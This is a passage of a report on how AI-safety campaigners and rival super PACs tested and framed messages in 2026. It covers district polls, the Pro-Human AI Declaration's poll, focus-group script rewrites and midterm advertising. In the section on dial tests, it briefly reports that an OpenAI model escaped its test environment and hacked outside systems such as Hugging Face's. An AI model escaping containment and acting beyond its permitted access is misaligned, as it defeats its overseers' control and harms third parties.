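The British campaign group ControlAI had a different problem, a small audience. The videos on its own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, so it paid people with larger audiences to deliver the message. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The message still included the threat to life, as one of the sponsored titles promised a trick that "Could Stop AI From Killing You". The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects on AI safety, and its head of communications, Ben Cumming, stressed that the cause unites people from left and right. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites Seismic's finding that the public ranks existential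 risk lowest, but nobody quoted in the article says that this finding, or Social Change Lab's, changed what they made.

Social Change Lab meant its results to be used. In its Manifund proposal, it committed to advising at least two major AI advocacy organisations on messaging, briefing at least five large funders and holding a workshop for campaigners. These are plans, and no campaign or funder is known to have said publicly that it changed its approach as a result. The clearest example of someone persuaded by the results is the founder, who uses both studies to argue against opening with extinction but doesn't report running a campaign. By the time the trial came out, Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation, was already preparing for an election year in which it would run adverts on children's safety.

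### Polling two lawmakers' own voters

Preemption returned in 2026 in a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, commissioned a poll in each lawmaker's district and published both in June. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) lists these results:

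| Response | Obernolte's district (866 likely voters) | Trahan's district (637 likely voters) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed weakening laws on catastrophic risk | 56% | 63% |
| Less likely to back a candidate who supported that | 43% | 58% |
| Opposed weakening chatbot laws | 58% | 71% |
| Less likely to back a candidate who supported that | 53% | 66% |

Tech Oversight asked about both chatbot laws and catastrophic-risk laws. Chatbot laws came out ahead on every measure, but in Obernolte's district the lead on opposition was only two points, which could be due to chance. The gap there was larger on voting, where 53 percent would hold support for weakening chatbot laws against a candidate, compared with 43 percent for catastrophic-risk laws. As with SB 1047 in 2024, fewer voters would act on a view than held it. The gap between the two subjects suggests that children and chatbots help a campaign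 most when it wants to frighten an incumbent.

Catastrophic risk did much better in Tech Oversight's polls than in Seismic's ranking, partly because the questions were so different. Seismic ranked messages about extinction against messages about jobs and children, while Tech Oversight asked whether voters wanted to weaken protections, and few people like the sound of weakening a safety law. Tech Oversight's release describes the lawmakers' aim as weakening or "watering down" laws. Supporters of the bill would probably have talked about one national standard, but the release gives no sign that voters heard that argument. The polls are therefore weak evidence of how voters would judge the bill after hearing both sides.

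The polls were meant to put pressure on two named people, and a coalition was also pressing one of them, Trahan. In late May, Tech Oversight had led more than 40 child-safety, labour, environmental and watchdog organisations in urging her to reject any deal that would include state AI laws. The polls supported that demand. Sacha Haworth, Tech Oversight's executive director, then listed child safety first among the protections the bill would trade away, ahead of civil rights and consumer protection.

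### Ng's objection

Andrew Ng wrote *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* in the week the White House proposed a national framework for AI that included preemption, which he supports. He had learned from Weiss-Blatt's newsletter about a large study in which a UK group tested alarming messages about AI. According to Ng, the study found that warnings of extinction had largely failed and that warnings about AI-enabled warfare and environmental harm resonated better. He added that job loss and harm to children motivate people to act. He doesn't name the study, but most of his description fits Social Change Lab's trial. The remark about children doesn't fit that trial and may come from Seismic's work.

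Ng accepts that these are serious subjects. He calls warfare with AI alarming and job losses tragic, and writes about children's welfare as a father. But he objects that groups take a one-sided view of complicated issues for their own benefit. For example, he argues that people think data centres do far more environmental damage than they do, and that companies that overhired during the pandemic now blame AI for layoffs. He compares the result to nuclear power, where exaggerated fears, which he says oil companies helped to spread, held back plants and led to millions of early deaths from air pollution.

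Part of this is a dispute about facts, and as in Weiss-Blatt's case, a message test can't settle it. Ng doesn't give evidence in his letter for his claims about data centres or layoffs, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others suggesting that AI is already affecting entry-level work. A campaign that talks about jobs should be able to defend that research as well as its poll numbers.

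Ng also suggests judging a group's sincerity by whether its position is consistent or it promotes whatever concerns it thinks will sway the public at the moment. Common Sense Media easily passes this test, since it campaigned on children's behalf before it campaigned about AI. The Seismic paper is a harder case. Its four authors count themselves among people "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", yet they advise campaigners to talk to the public about something else. They also explain that the story of Adam Raine's death makes such deaths seem more common than they may be, but conclude that vivid stories of present harm are useful for raising the importance of AI policy "regardless of how common they may be".

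That passage comes close to what Ng objects to, because it recommends a story partly for how the story will distort people's sense of how often something happens. A campaigner could tell the same story honestly by adding how rare or uncertain such cases are, but the paper doesn't recommend this. Giving such advice doesn't imply indifference to children, since someone can fear extinction most and still sincerely want chatbots to stop harming teenagers. A group would look insincere if it opposed a good child-safety law because the law did nothing about superintelligence, or if it lost interest in children once the law had passed.

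Some communication research favours less alarming messages. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates to move away from stories of inevitable harm and to explain how people can design AI openly, so that it reduces bias and serves the public. A campaign could cite this report as a reason to avoid frightening people.

### Would laws won this way reduce catastrophic risk?

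No campaign group is known to have answered Ng directly. The closest thing to a reply is the earlier "spillover" argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Public anger about one harm, such as suicides linked to chatbots, puts pressure on legislators. If they respond with safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers, those tools can later be used against catastrophic risks too. Parents would get what they had asked for without being misled. The paper compares spillover to the way separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy gradually became a single environmental agenda.

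The paper calls the comparison with environmental policy only a heuristic. It acknowledges that campaigns could stall at age restrictions, parental controls or content warnings, which may calm the public without giving regulators any new ability. It also predicts a backlash in which opponents portray concern about AI as moral panic, and Ng's letter is a fairly good example.

The founder offers a British precedent. The death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful posts on Instagram, helped to produce the Online Safety Act, which gave platforms duties well beyond the original case. But the law expanded from one kind of online harm to others, and the founder concedes that the overlap with the rules needed for frontier AI is the least proven part of the argument. The same essay mentions experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the US and UK, in which reading about existential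 risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. The spillover argument needs evidence that people who mobilise over children go on to support laws against catastrophe, and the experiments don't provide it.

The two kinds of law can remain separate. California has different laws for chatbots and for catastrophic risk, so Tech Oversight could ask Obernolte's voters about each in its own question. Child safety also doesn't seem to be the main reason SB 53 passed, as Wiener promoted it mainly as a transparency law.

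The child-safety argument has done more to defend catastrophic-risk laws than to pass them. A federal ban on all state AI laws would threaten every one of them, so any argument that defeats the ban protects them all. When the Senate rejected such a ban in July 2025, senators who may have cared mostly about children kept the way open for SB 53. Their concern for children did not have to spill over into concern about catastrophic risk.

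Supporters of preemption can respond by exempting children, as Cruz tried to do. The framework that Ng praises would let states enforce general consumer-protection laws and control where data centres go, but stop them from limiting AI development. That might satisfy a parent, but a campaigner who fears catastrophe would lose the laws that matter most, which govern how companies build and test their models. Tech Oversight claims that under the Obernolte–Trahan bill, companies could also escape chatbot safety laws and children's design codes by arguing that these regulate model development. This is a legal prediction by an opponent of the bill, but it has some merit, because a rule that a chatbot must not encourage self-harm may require a company to change how it trains the model. The more child-safety laws regulate training and testing, as a clause in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on testing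 chatbots before release would, the harder it becomes to exempt them from preemption without also exempting some of the rules on catastrophic risk.

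## How did company accountability enter the Pro-Human AI Declaration and its adverts?

The clause on testing chatbots before release comes from *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a list of 33 principles that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published on 4 March 2026. One of its five headings is company accountability, meaning that AI companies should be legally responsible for the harm their systems cause. FLI had agreed the text with a coalition at a closed meeting in New Orleans in late January, and launched its "Protect What's Human" advertising campaign on 9 February. It polled voters on the principles on 19 and 20 February, about three weeks after the text was agreed and ten days after the adverts began.

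### The New Orleans meeting

The Verge dated the meeting to "early January", in an article whose opening the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) reprints. That is probably a mistake, because the declaration is dated 26 to 28 January. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's War Room who signed the declaration at the meeting, gives a similar timeline in Joebot's *TIME Keeps on Slipping into the Future*. He recalls that a journalist first contacted him in January and interviewed him in New Orleans a couple of weeks later.

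About 90 people attended, and none of them knew who else was coming. Church leaders and conservative academics sat with union representatives and supporters of Bernie Sanders. FLI kept AI companies out. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, called this "a very deliberate design choice" because companies tend to dominate such conferences. AIChief's *AI's Political Resistance Rises* (2026), which retells a report by The Verge, includes her remarks to that site. FLI's 2017 principles on AI had attracted Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. Executives like them would have been much less likely to accept a clause that made executives liable to criminal penalties.

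Several guests at the meeting already worked on liability. The meeting's web page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists Megan Garcia, who sued Google and Character.AI after the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer. It also lists staff from Encode and Economic Security California, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, and a lawyer who researches liability at the Institute for Law & AI. The accountability clauses probably came from work like theirs, though no participant is known to have said who proposed which clause.

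Polling had a small part in the meeting. Richardson reports in *Keep the Future Human* that FLI's Anthony Aguirre opened by telling guests that 95 percent of both Democrats and Republicans want AI regulated. He may have been stretching a figure Tegmark had quoted from FLI's 2025 survey, in which 95 percent did not want a race to superintelligence. The guest list also included Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute and Bobby Halick, who works with social media creators to spread "research backed messages about AI safety". Either could have brought test results, but there is no sign that anyone used such results to draft a clause.

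Hardin (2026) reports in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that the declaration was written in several workshops, ratified in New Orleans and then finalised. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft it without attending. Guests seem to have voted on the individual positions, because AIChief reports that the least popular one had 94 percent approval in the room. This is the only known measurement of opinion from before the text was finished, and it covered 90 invited people.

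### What the declaration asks of companies

The five headings are "Keeping Humans in Charge", "Avoiding Concentration of Power", "Protecting the Human Experience", "Human Agency and Liberty" and "Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies". The last has seven clauses. The table shows likely voters' responses to each clause in the February poll, first rated alone and then in a choice against another principle. The figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), which contains the poll's questions and percentages.

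| Accountability clause, paraphrased | Agreed | Share of choices won against other principles |
|---|---|---|
| Executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children, or for catastrophic harm, should face criminal penalties | 77% | 60% |
| Developers and deployers are liable for defects, misrepresented capabilities and inadequate safety controls | 73% | 54% |
| After an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why and who is responsible | 75% | 52% |
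| Independent safety standards and rigorous oversight should govern AI development | 72% | 46% |
| Companies cannot use AI as a shield against legal responsibility | 71% | 44% |
| AI that does the work of doctors, lawyers or therapists must meet the same professional duties | 66% | 41% |
| AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them | 72% | 33% |

The declaration's liability clauses go further than SB 53, which created no new liability. They would make companies liable and extend the time limits on lawsuits to allow for harms that emerge slowly.

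Accountability also suits a mixed coalition, because people can agree that a company should be held responsible for harm without agreeing on which harm matters most. The clause on criminal penalties covers both systems aimed at children and catastrophic harm, so Garcia and someone who fears extinction could support it for different reasons. But the 77 percent figure doesn't measure support for prosecuting executives over a catastrophe alone. The clause may have polled better than the other six largely because it mentions children.

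### How the poll worked

Tavern Research conducted the poll with FLI. It interviewed 1,004 likely voters online, and the margin of error was 4.7 points. It weighted the sample to match the 2024 electorate and by respondents' answers to attention checks, which included questions about fictional politicians. Respondents first chose one statement from each of six opposing pairs, five for the declaration's headings and one covering them all. They then rated the principles one at a time, and finally chose between two principles at a time.

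| Subject of the pair | Chose FLI's statement | Chose the opposing statement | Average share of later choices won by clauses under that heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five headings together | 80% | 10% | Not applicable |
| Human control | 77% | 11% | 57% |
| Liberty and data rights | 73% | 13% | 53% |
| Children and relationships | 73% | 15% | 54% |
| Company accountability | 72% | 15% | 47% |
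| Concentration of power | 69% | 16% | 37% |

(The last column gives simple averages of FLI's published figures.)

When voters chose between FLI's position and an opposing one, company accountability for harm did almost as well as FLI's position on children. When they had to choose among FLI's own principles, accountability fell behind because more voters cared about who controls AI and what it does to children. This result is useful for a campaign that has room for only one theme.

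Hardin's press release also reported that 83 percent agreed with the "most popular" principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77 percent with the "second most popular", that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment. These percentages come from agreement ratings, but the labels don't match those ratings, in which 85 percent agreed that humans should be able to understand, guide, limit and override AI, and 78 percent that AI should identify itself as artificial. Hardin appears to have taken the ranking from a different question, which asked people to choose between principles. The principle on control won 70 percent of the time and the one on children 69 percent.

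The six-point gap between control, at 83, and children, at 77, may also be due to their places in the list of statements. One statement, about companies honestly describing what their systems can do, appeared twice in the questionnaire. Eighty-three percent agreed with it when it came seventh, and 76 percent when it came thirty-third. Strong disagreement rose from 1 to 8 percent, and it was similarly high for almost every statement in the second half of the list. Some people were probably tired or clicking carelessly by then, since 8 percent also strongly disagreed that companies must not be allowed to exploit children, a view few people can really hold. The ratings for accountability, which came last, may therefore be a few points too low.

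The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *New Poll* (2026), puts the 83 percent for honesty in its section on accountability and omits the 76 percent that the same sentence received among the accountability questions. It also opens by claiming that more than eight in ten voters want AI companies held accountable for harms, but the accountability pair drew 72 percent and none of the seven clauses reached 80.

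### Does anyone hold the opposing positions?

The opposing statement on control began, "AI should run with more independence because speed and scale matter." A lobbyist would probably not put that in an advert. Opponents of SB 1047 talked about costs, vague language and companies leaving California, and did not ask for AI to be freer from human control. The rest of the statement, on relying on good engineering and fast fixes, is closer to what companies argue.

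The opposing statement on accountability was more realistic than the one on control. It proposed limiting accountability to real negligence and fraud, protecting developers who acted in good faith, and keeping oversight light. It included a warning, similar to that of SB 1047's opponents, that sweeping liability would push innovation elsewhere, and it allowed for "simple standards". FLI's 72 to 15 lead on accountability is better evidence than its 77 to 11 lead on control, because voters rejected an argument that people actually make.

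FLI's side still had advantages. Its statements used ordinary words such as "honest", "family" and "harms", while the opposing ones were full of jargon such as "safe harbors", "inference" and "incumbents". Each of FLI's statements also combined several popular demands, so a voter who wanted honest reporting of failures but worried about large lawsuits had to accept the lawsuits or give up the reporting. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, support for a ban fell sharply when mandatory standards were offered as an alternative, but FLI's pairs offered voters no such middle position.

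The pairs also omitted the most prominent arguments of 2026. No pair covered whether Congress or the states should make the rules. The Daily Wire describes an advert by the Innovation Council, a technology advocacy group, in which a woman asks a chatbot for help with Father's Day. The chatbot replies that under New York's guidelines it must call the occasion "Non-Gestating Parents' Day", and a voiceover blames "liberal lawmakers" who want to regulate AI on their own terms. The advert attacks the people who would write the rules and doesn't argue for speed or light oversight. Among Trump voters, 73 percent chose FLI's combined statement, but the poll can't show how many would have done so after seeing the advert.

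The 62 to 25 result in the SB 1047 poll that Dean Ball helped to write is probably a better guide to public opinion on a real bill that imposes liability than the 72 to 15 result.

### What the poll decided

The draft on the meeting's web page has 34 entries, counting the honesty clause twice, under control and accountability. Tavern Research polled 34 statements in the same order, with the same repetition, so it was evidently working from an existing draft. The published declaration has the clause once, under control. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), a petition by an international campaigning group, dates the declaration to 28 January.

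The poll also used plainer language than the declaration, with "limit" in place of "proscribe" and "make them dependent or less capable" in place of "enfeeble". FLI could have used the poll to improve the declaration's wording, but it did not adopt these versions. It did not drop the principles that polled worst either. The prohibition on superintelligence, carried over from FLI's 2025 statement, won only 43 percent of its comparisons, tying for twenty-fifth out of 33, but it is still the third principle in the declaration.

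Javorsky told The Verge that the poll was meant to check the conference's conclusions, saying "you have to actually validate those with real people." The poll therefore played a supporting role, while the coalition chose the subjects and most of the wording through negotiation.

FLI may have run an earlier selection test that it kept private. The file name of the February results includes "v2", which could refer to a revised questionnaire or a previous poll. When FLI launched the adverts, it also claimed that large majorities in all five target states strongly supported regulating AI, but *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) gives no figures and names no survey. No message test of the adverts or the declaration is known from before February.

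### The "Hands" advert

FLI planned to spend up to $8 million on "Protect What's Human", starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. It had two one-minute adverts, "Hands" and "Wisdom". According to Cardinal & Pine, a North Carolina news site, the adverts show farmers in their wheat fields, carpenters at work and parents talking with their children.

The narrator of "Hands" begins by saying that "our hands built America". He or she adds that people have always had tools, but the tools never replaced the people who held them, because a machine can't take pride in a day's work or teach a son right from wrong. Combs quotes the closing text, "Protect what's human, regulate AI", in *'Protect what's human'*.

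The two adverts cover jobs and children, but more gently than the message tests of the previous autumn did. "Hands" presents work as a source of pride and a child as someone a parent teaches, and it doesn't mention layoffs or suicide. Neither advert's published narration mentions extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. In "Wisdom", the narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with real friends, teachers and first dates, and argues that "we should have a say" in the future of AI.

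The published narration also omits company accountability, with no blame for any company and no mention of lawsuits, penalties or safety tests. Its only demand is "Regulate AI", which anyone who wanted any rule at all could support. The people promoting the adverts were more specific. In the launch release, Aguirre accused Silicon Valley corporations of designing technology to replace people, and Garcia criticised "machines designed to get more clicks for money". Aguirre told Cardinal & Pine that AI should undergo external testing before release, as medicines do, and that there was "a matter of a year or two" to act. He also spoke openly to reporters about risks "to the human race as a whole", which FLI left out of the adverts.

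The February poll can't have led to that decision, because the adverts were already on the air. The declaration may not have influenced the adverts much either. The meeting ended only 12 days before the launch, and FLI had probably begun producing them by then.

FLI hoped to reach lawmakers through their voters. Cardinal & Pine reports that FLI spent $1.2 million in North Carolina to convince state legislators that they were running out of time. Hardin's release says the campaign sought federal and state rules, and that several of the five states were considering AI laws. All five elect a US senator in 2026, and the release criticises the election debate for leaving out ordinary people's views. However, FLI is a charity that can't campaign for or against candidates, and the adverts didn't target any particular legislator or bill.

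The adverts' effect is hard to judge, and FLI has published no measurement of it. The February poll was national and did not ask whether people had seen the adverts. FLI could have compared opinion in the five states with opinion in similar states before and after the launch, but it is not known to have done so. In March, Governor Ron DeSantis ordered Florida's agencies to work with FLI on protecting families from AI harm, including through a form for reporting incidents. Florida was not one of the five states, so the partnership is weak evidence that the adverts worked.

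### A text broad enough for both camps

Weingarten told The Verge that her union could argue for children's safety on its own, but that politicians would find it harder to ignore a coalition that included other unions, religious groups and political opponents. Alan Minsky, who runs Progressive Democrats of America, expected no significant opposition from the left or the right.

Most of the recorded doubts came from signatories. Allen called the clause that AI should empower its users "a little too optimistic for me". He also argued that nobody can engineer pro-human feeling, although the campaign had up to $8 million for adverts. Project Liberty Institute noted when it signed that some liability provisions would "need elaboration" before they could become policy. Accountability was therefore one of the least settled parts of the text, even though 72 percent of voters had endorsed FLI's statement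 of it.

Signing was easy despite such doubts, because signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. FLI wrote the preamble itself, including the phrase "race to replace". The meeting's web page lists staff from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the American Civil Liberties Union, but neither organisation has endorsed the declaration. Their reasons are not public.

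The declaration's broad wording can hide disagreement about what to do next. It rejects exempting AI corporations from oversight but doesn't say whether Congress or the states should provide that oversight, which was the main question in the preemption fight. Its accountability clauses also don't specify who would write the independent safety standards. A conservative who distrusts state regulators and a union that relies on them could both sign the declaration and then lobby for opposing bills.

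Other campaigners made the accountability message sharper than FLI had. Ekō's petition for the declaration accuses "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" of treating the world as a laboratory. *Sign If You Agree*, another petition for it, has the subtitle "Protect People, Not Big Tech's Profits" and begins with control over personal data. The Philadelphia Inquirer emphasized control and accountability when it described the declaration in April.

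Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, directed its accountability message at a specific legislator. MacKenzie, in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, describes adverts asking voters in Lori Trahan's district to call her and sign a petition at NoBigTechImmunity.com. The word "immunity" presents a dispute about which level of government makes the rules as a question of whether companies will escape the law. The adverts concern one bill, and Trahan could respond by changing her position, whereas a legislator who saw "Hands" could agree with all of it and still vote for preemption.

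## How were messages rewritten between tests in 2026, and what reached the election adverts?

FLI polled its principles after agreeing on them and kept its wording. By contrast, in the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious tested a script about the risks of AI on focus groups, rewrote the passages that had failed, and tested the new version on groups about two weeks later. Its summary is the most detailed public account of how testing changed a message about AI. The US midterm elections followed on 3 November, and two rival networks of political committees spent more than $100 million on them.

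### Two rounds of dial tests

Engagious held its groups on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. It recruited conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script made its argument in four steps:

1. AI already causes problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. More serious problems are emerging, as a recent incident shows.
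3. In future, people could use AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, and AI could become a threat by itself.
4. The government should therefore adopt six specific measures.

The measures were safety tests by the Department of Energy, mandatory incident reports, a "kill switch" for a crisis, tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. The kill switch was a safe choice because an off switch had done well in the AI Policy Institute's June survey.

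The script began with present harms, as the Seismic paper had advised. Engagious wanted to win listeners' trust with familiar problems and then persuade them about catastrophe directly, rather than rely on support for one kind of law spilling over to another.

That second part failed in July. The script told people to worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious then replaced these warnings with a real event. In July 2026 an OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment where the company was testing it and hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most of the August respondents had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says listeners no longer dismissed the future problems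 as fearmongering.

The second change replaced the claim that AI is "making people dumber" with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better, especially with liberals. Respondents who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber, although they did worry about its effect on children's education. The new phrase was easier to agree with partly because it was harder to contradict. Listeners can check "making people dumber" against their own experience, and research could disprove it, but "dehumanizing" is a judgment that they can interpret to fit their own complaints.

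In the August script, Engagious also acknowledged that the risk sounds like science fiction or Hollywood. Respondents then mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. The firm suggests that the films gave people a familiar reference point. That may be true, but the word "Hollywood" is likely to make people think of films whether or not the argument has persuaded them.

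The July groups had supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign that only wanted those laws could have skipped the third step of the argument. The rewriting mattered for a campaign that also wanted the public to take the danger seriously, perhaps because it expected to ask for more later.

Conservatives accepted regulation only "grudgingly" and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. FLI's "Hands" advert had ended with that kind of general demand. Liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules and that the government could enforce them. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

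### What the dial tests leave open

Engagious doesn't give the size of its groups, which are small in any dial test. The firm also changed at least three things between July and August, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the incident, the new word or the admission about science fiction. The second round may have used different people, and AI was in the news throughout those weeks. Most respondents had missed the coverage of the Hugging Face attack, so it can't explain much, but other stories could have made them more receptive. Engagious could have ruled out most of these explanations by randomly giving half of the August respondents the old script.

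The evidence is weaker for the order of the argument than for the change of example. Engagious started with the theory that present harms should come first, and it reports no group that heard about the catastrophe first. The groups showed that this order can work, but not that it works better than another order.

The firm also tested a script for the other side, which promised better health, longer lives, more food and an "infinitely patient tutor" for every child. Respondents didn't believe much of it. But the arguments Engagious describes are all promises about the technology, while opponents of regulation in 2026 mostly warned about conflicting state laws and losing to China. The safety messages were therefore tested against a weak version of the opposing case, as they were with several of the statements in FLI's February poll.

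The August groups are reason enough to try the incident in a larger, randomised test, but not enough for campaigners to proceed "knowing that your message will work", as Engagious tells prospective clients they can.

Engagious documented how a script changed but does not name a client. A pro-regulation group probably paid for the work, because the summary presents the six measures as regulations that "we need", which is how an advocate would put it. No group has publicly claimed the tests, no campaign has said that it used them, and there is no documented use of the script.

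### Two networks with opposite aims

The two networks that spent the most on AI in the midterms consist largely of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors are Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It has a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic one, Think Big.

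Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose it. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* lists three committees tied to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action: Defending Our Values for Republicans, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Axios reported that Anthropic had given only its initial $20 million, but Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributes half of the $80 million to Anthropic. The company may have given more after the Axios report.

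*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred anyone from spending its money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million. Anthropic's restriction may have affected what viewers saw, because a nonprofit can use such money to praise a lawmaker's bill but not to ask for votes.

### What the adverts said

Public First Action's first advert, in February 2026, was of this kind. It ran in Tennessee and supported Senator Marsha Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act and a bill to write into law Donald Trump's call for a national AI framework. The second bill was an odd choice because the group wants states to keep their power over AI. In Nebraska, Defending Our Values ran an advert backing Senator Pete Ricketts, who wants to keep advanced AI chips away from foreign adversaries. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*,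 which describes both adverts, also reports that Public First Action sent candidates a questionnaire about transparency, children, jobs, national security and whistleblowers.

Stewart later summed up the cause as protecting children, defending workers and keeping technology from China. Children and jobs were also the strongest themes in Seismic's test, but the network has not cited that test or any other. The adverts suggest that Public First instead found politicians with a suitable record and took each advert's topic from that record. Blackburn was already known for her work on children's online safety, and Ricketts already spoke about chips.

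Later in the campaign, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed guardrails, starting with more than $7 million for adverts. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*, the project featured Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, and Byron Donalds, a congressman running for governor of Florida. Leading the Future was also supporting Donalds. Two networks with opposite aims could both advertise for him, which suggests that neither made its position clear to voters.

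Leading the Future released its first two candidate adverts in December 2025. One supported Chris Gober, a lawyer seeking a Republican nomination in Texas. Gold (2025) noted in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the advert never mentioned AI directly and referred only to American technology investment and the race with China. The advert also called Gober a "Trump conservative". Another Texas advert promised that Jessica Steinmann would "promote and advance American innovation", back law enforcement and make life more affordable.

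The Texas Tribune (2026) examined Texas races and found that most adverts from both networks did not mention AI. It linked this to polls in which most voters were sceptical of AI and did not want data centres nearby. If that was the reason, Leading the Future used opinion research to decide what to leave out of its adverts. But the explanation is the newspaper's, and nobody at either network confirms it in the article.

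Unpopularity can't be the whole reason either, because Public First's committees also ran adverts that didn't mention AI, even though public opinion was on their side. Political Bytes (2026), which summarises reporting on both networks, says that their adverts concentrated on immigration and health care, and that political groups often fight over one issue by advertising on others that voters care about more. This fits the AI Policy Institute's 2024 finding that AI mattered less to Californian voters than other issues. A committee that wants a friendly legislator needs its candidate to win, and doesn't need to persuade anyone about AI.

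The practice leaves voters unaware of why an advert was made. Someone who saw the Gober advert learned that he supported Trump, but not that investors in AI companies had paid for it because of his views on regulation. The committees' names, such as American Mission and Jobs and Democracy, did not mention AI either. Andrew Ng had accused safety groups of promoting whatever would sway the public at the moment. Both networks were better examples of this than the groups he was criticising, since an advert about immigration from an AI committee doesn't mention the committee's own concern.

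The main exception was Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-sponsored the state's RAISE Act. The act requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Voters in this race did hear an argument about AI policy, as an early advert warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" and crush innovation.

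### What the networks disclosed about testing

Neither network has published a message test of its adverts or said which versions it rejected. It would be surprising if they had run none. Hewitt et al. (2024) report that one testing company, Swayable, ran advert experiments in support of Democrats in 20 of the 36 closest House races of 2022, and in every toss-up Senate race in 2020 and 2022. Political committees with tens of millions of dollars could easily afford the same service. Outsiders can't use the networks' private tests, if they exist, to learn why they chose children, chips or China as advert topics.

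The networks did release polls of how people planned to vote. Around the start of March, both gave Transformer surveys of the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, and Transformer published them in *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. George Conway, another candidate, had commissioned a third survey.

| Candidate | Public First Action's poll | Leading the Future's poll | Conway campaign's poll |
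|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% | 11% |
| Micah Lasher | 19% | 6% | Not reported |
| Jack Schlossberg | 18% | 23% | 25% |
| George Conway | 13% | 13% | Not reported |

Carson argued that Leading the Future had spent nearly $2 million smearing Bores, "and the result is that he's leading the primary". His poll could not show that the adverts caused the lead, because it did not compare voters who had seen them with voters who had not. Bores's one-point lead was also too small to mean much. Leading the Future's figures agreed with Conway's on Bores, which makes them look more credible, but its poll had the eventual winner, Lasher, at 6 percent. Each network published a number that suited its side, so these were supporting polls, used more to reassure donors and allies than to persuade voters.

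### The primary that both networks fought

The race for the 12th District drew far more AI money than any other. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Other technology donors helped push the total past $29 million, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Lasher won on 23 June and Bores came second.

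Leading the Future opposed Bores, the author of a state AI law, and he lost, but his defeat is poor evidence that its "patchwork" argument worked. Lasher had co-sponsored the same act and also campaigned on AI safety, and the networks had mostly left him alone. If voters had turned against state regulation, he should have suffered too. The adverts may have damaged Bores personally, or the money may have made no difference, since Lasher was already the favourite on prediction markets in March.

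It is also hard to say what Public First's $15 million achieved. WYSU concluded that the many adverts, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile in a crowded field. That could explain how a state legislator finished ahead of Schlossberg, a Kennedy with a large social media following, but both networks were making Bores better known at the same time. Lasher, who rejected the two companies' money, also chose children and jobs as themes. On election night he told the companies that he would not take his cues from either of them on "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment" (Fortune, 2026).

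The spending probably made AI more prominent. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that industry groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters, which is unlikely to have been their aim, since their adverts avoided the subject. Leading the Future also lost support among its own donors over the Bores race. Brockman withdrew from a planned second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not donate again.

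### The general election

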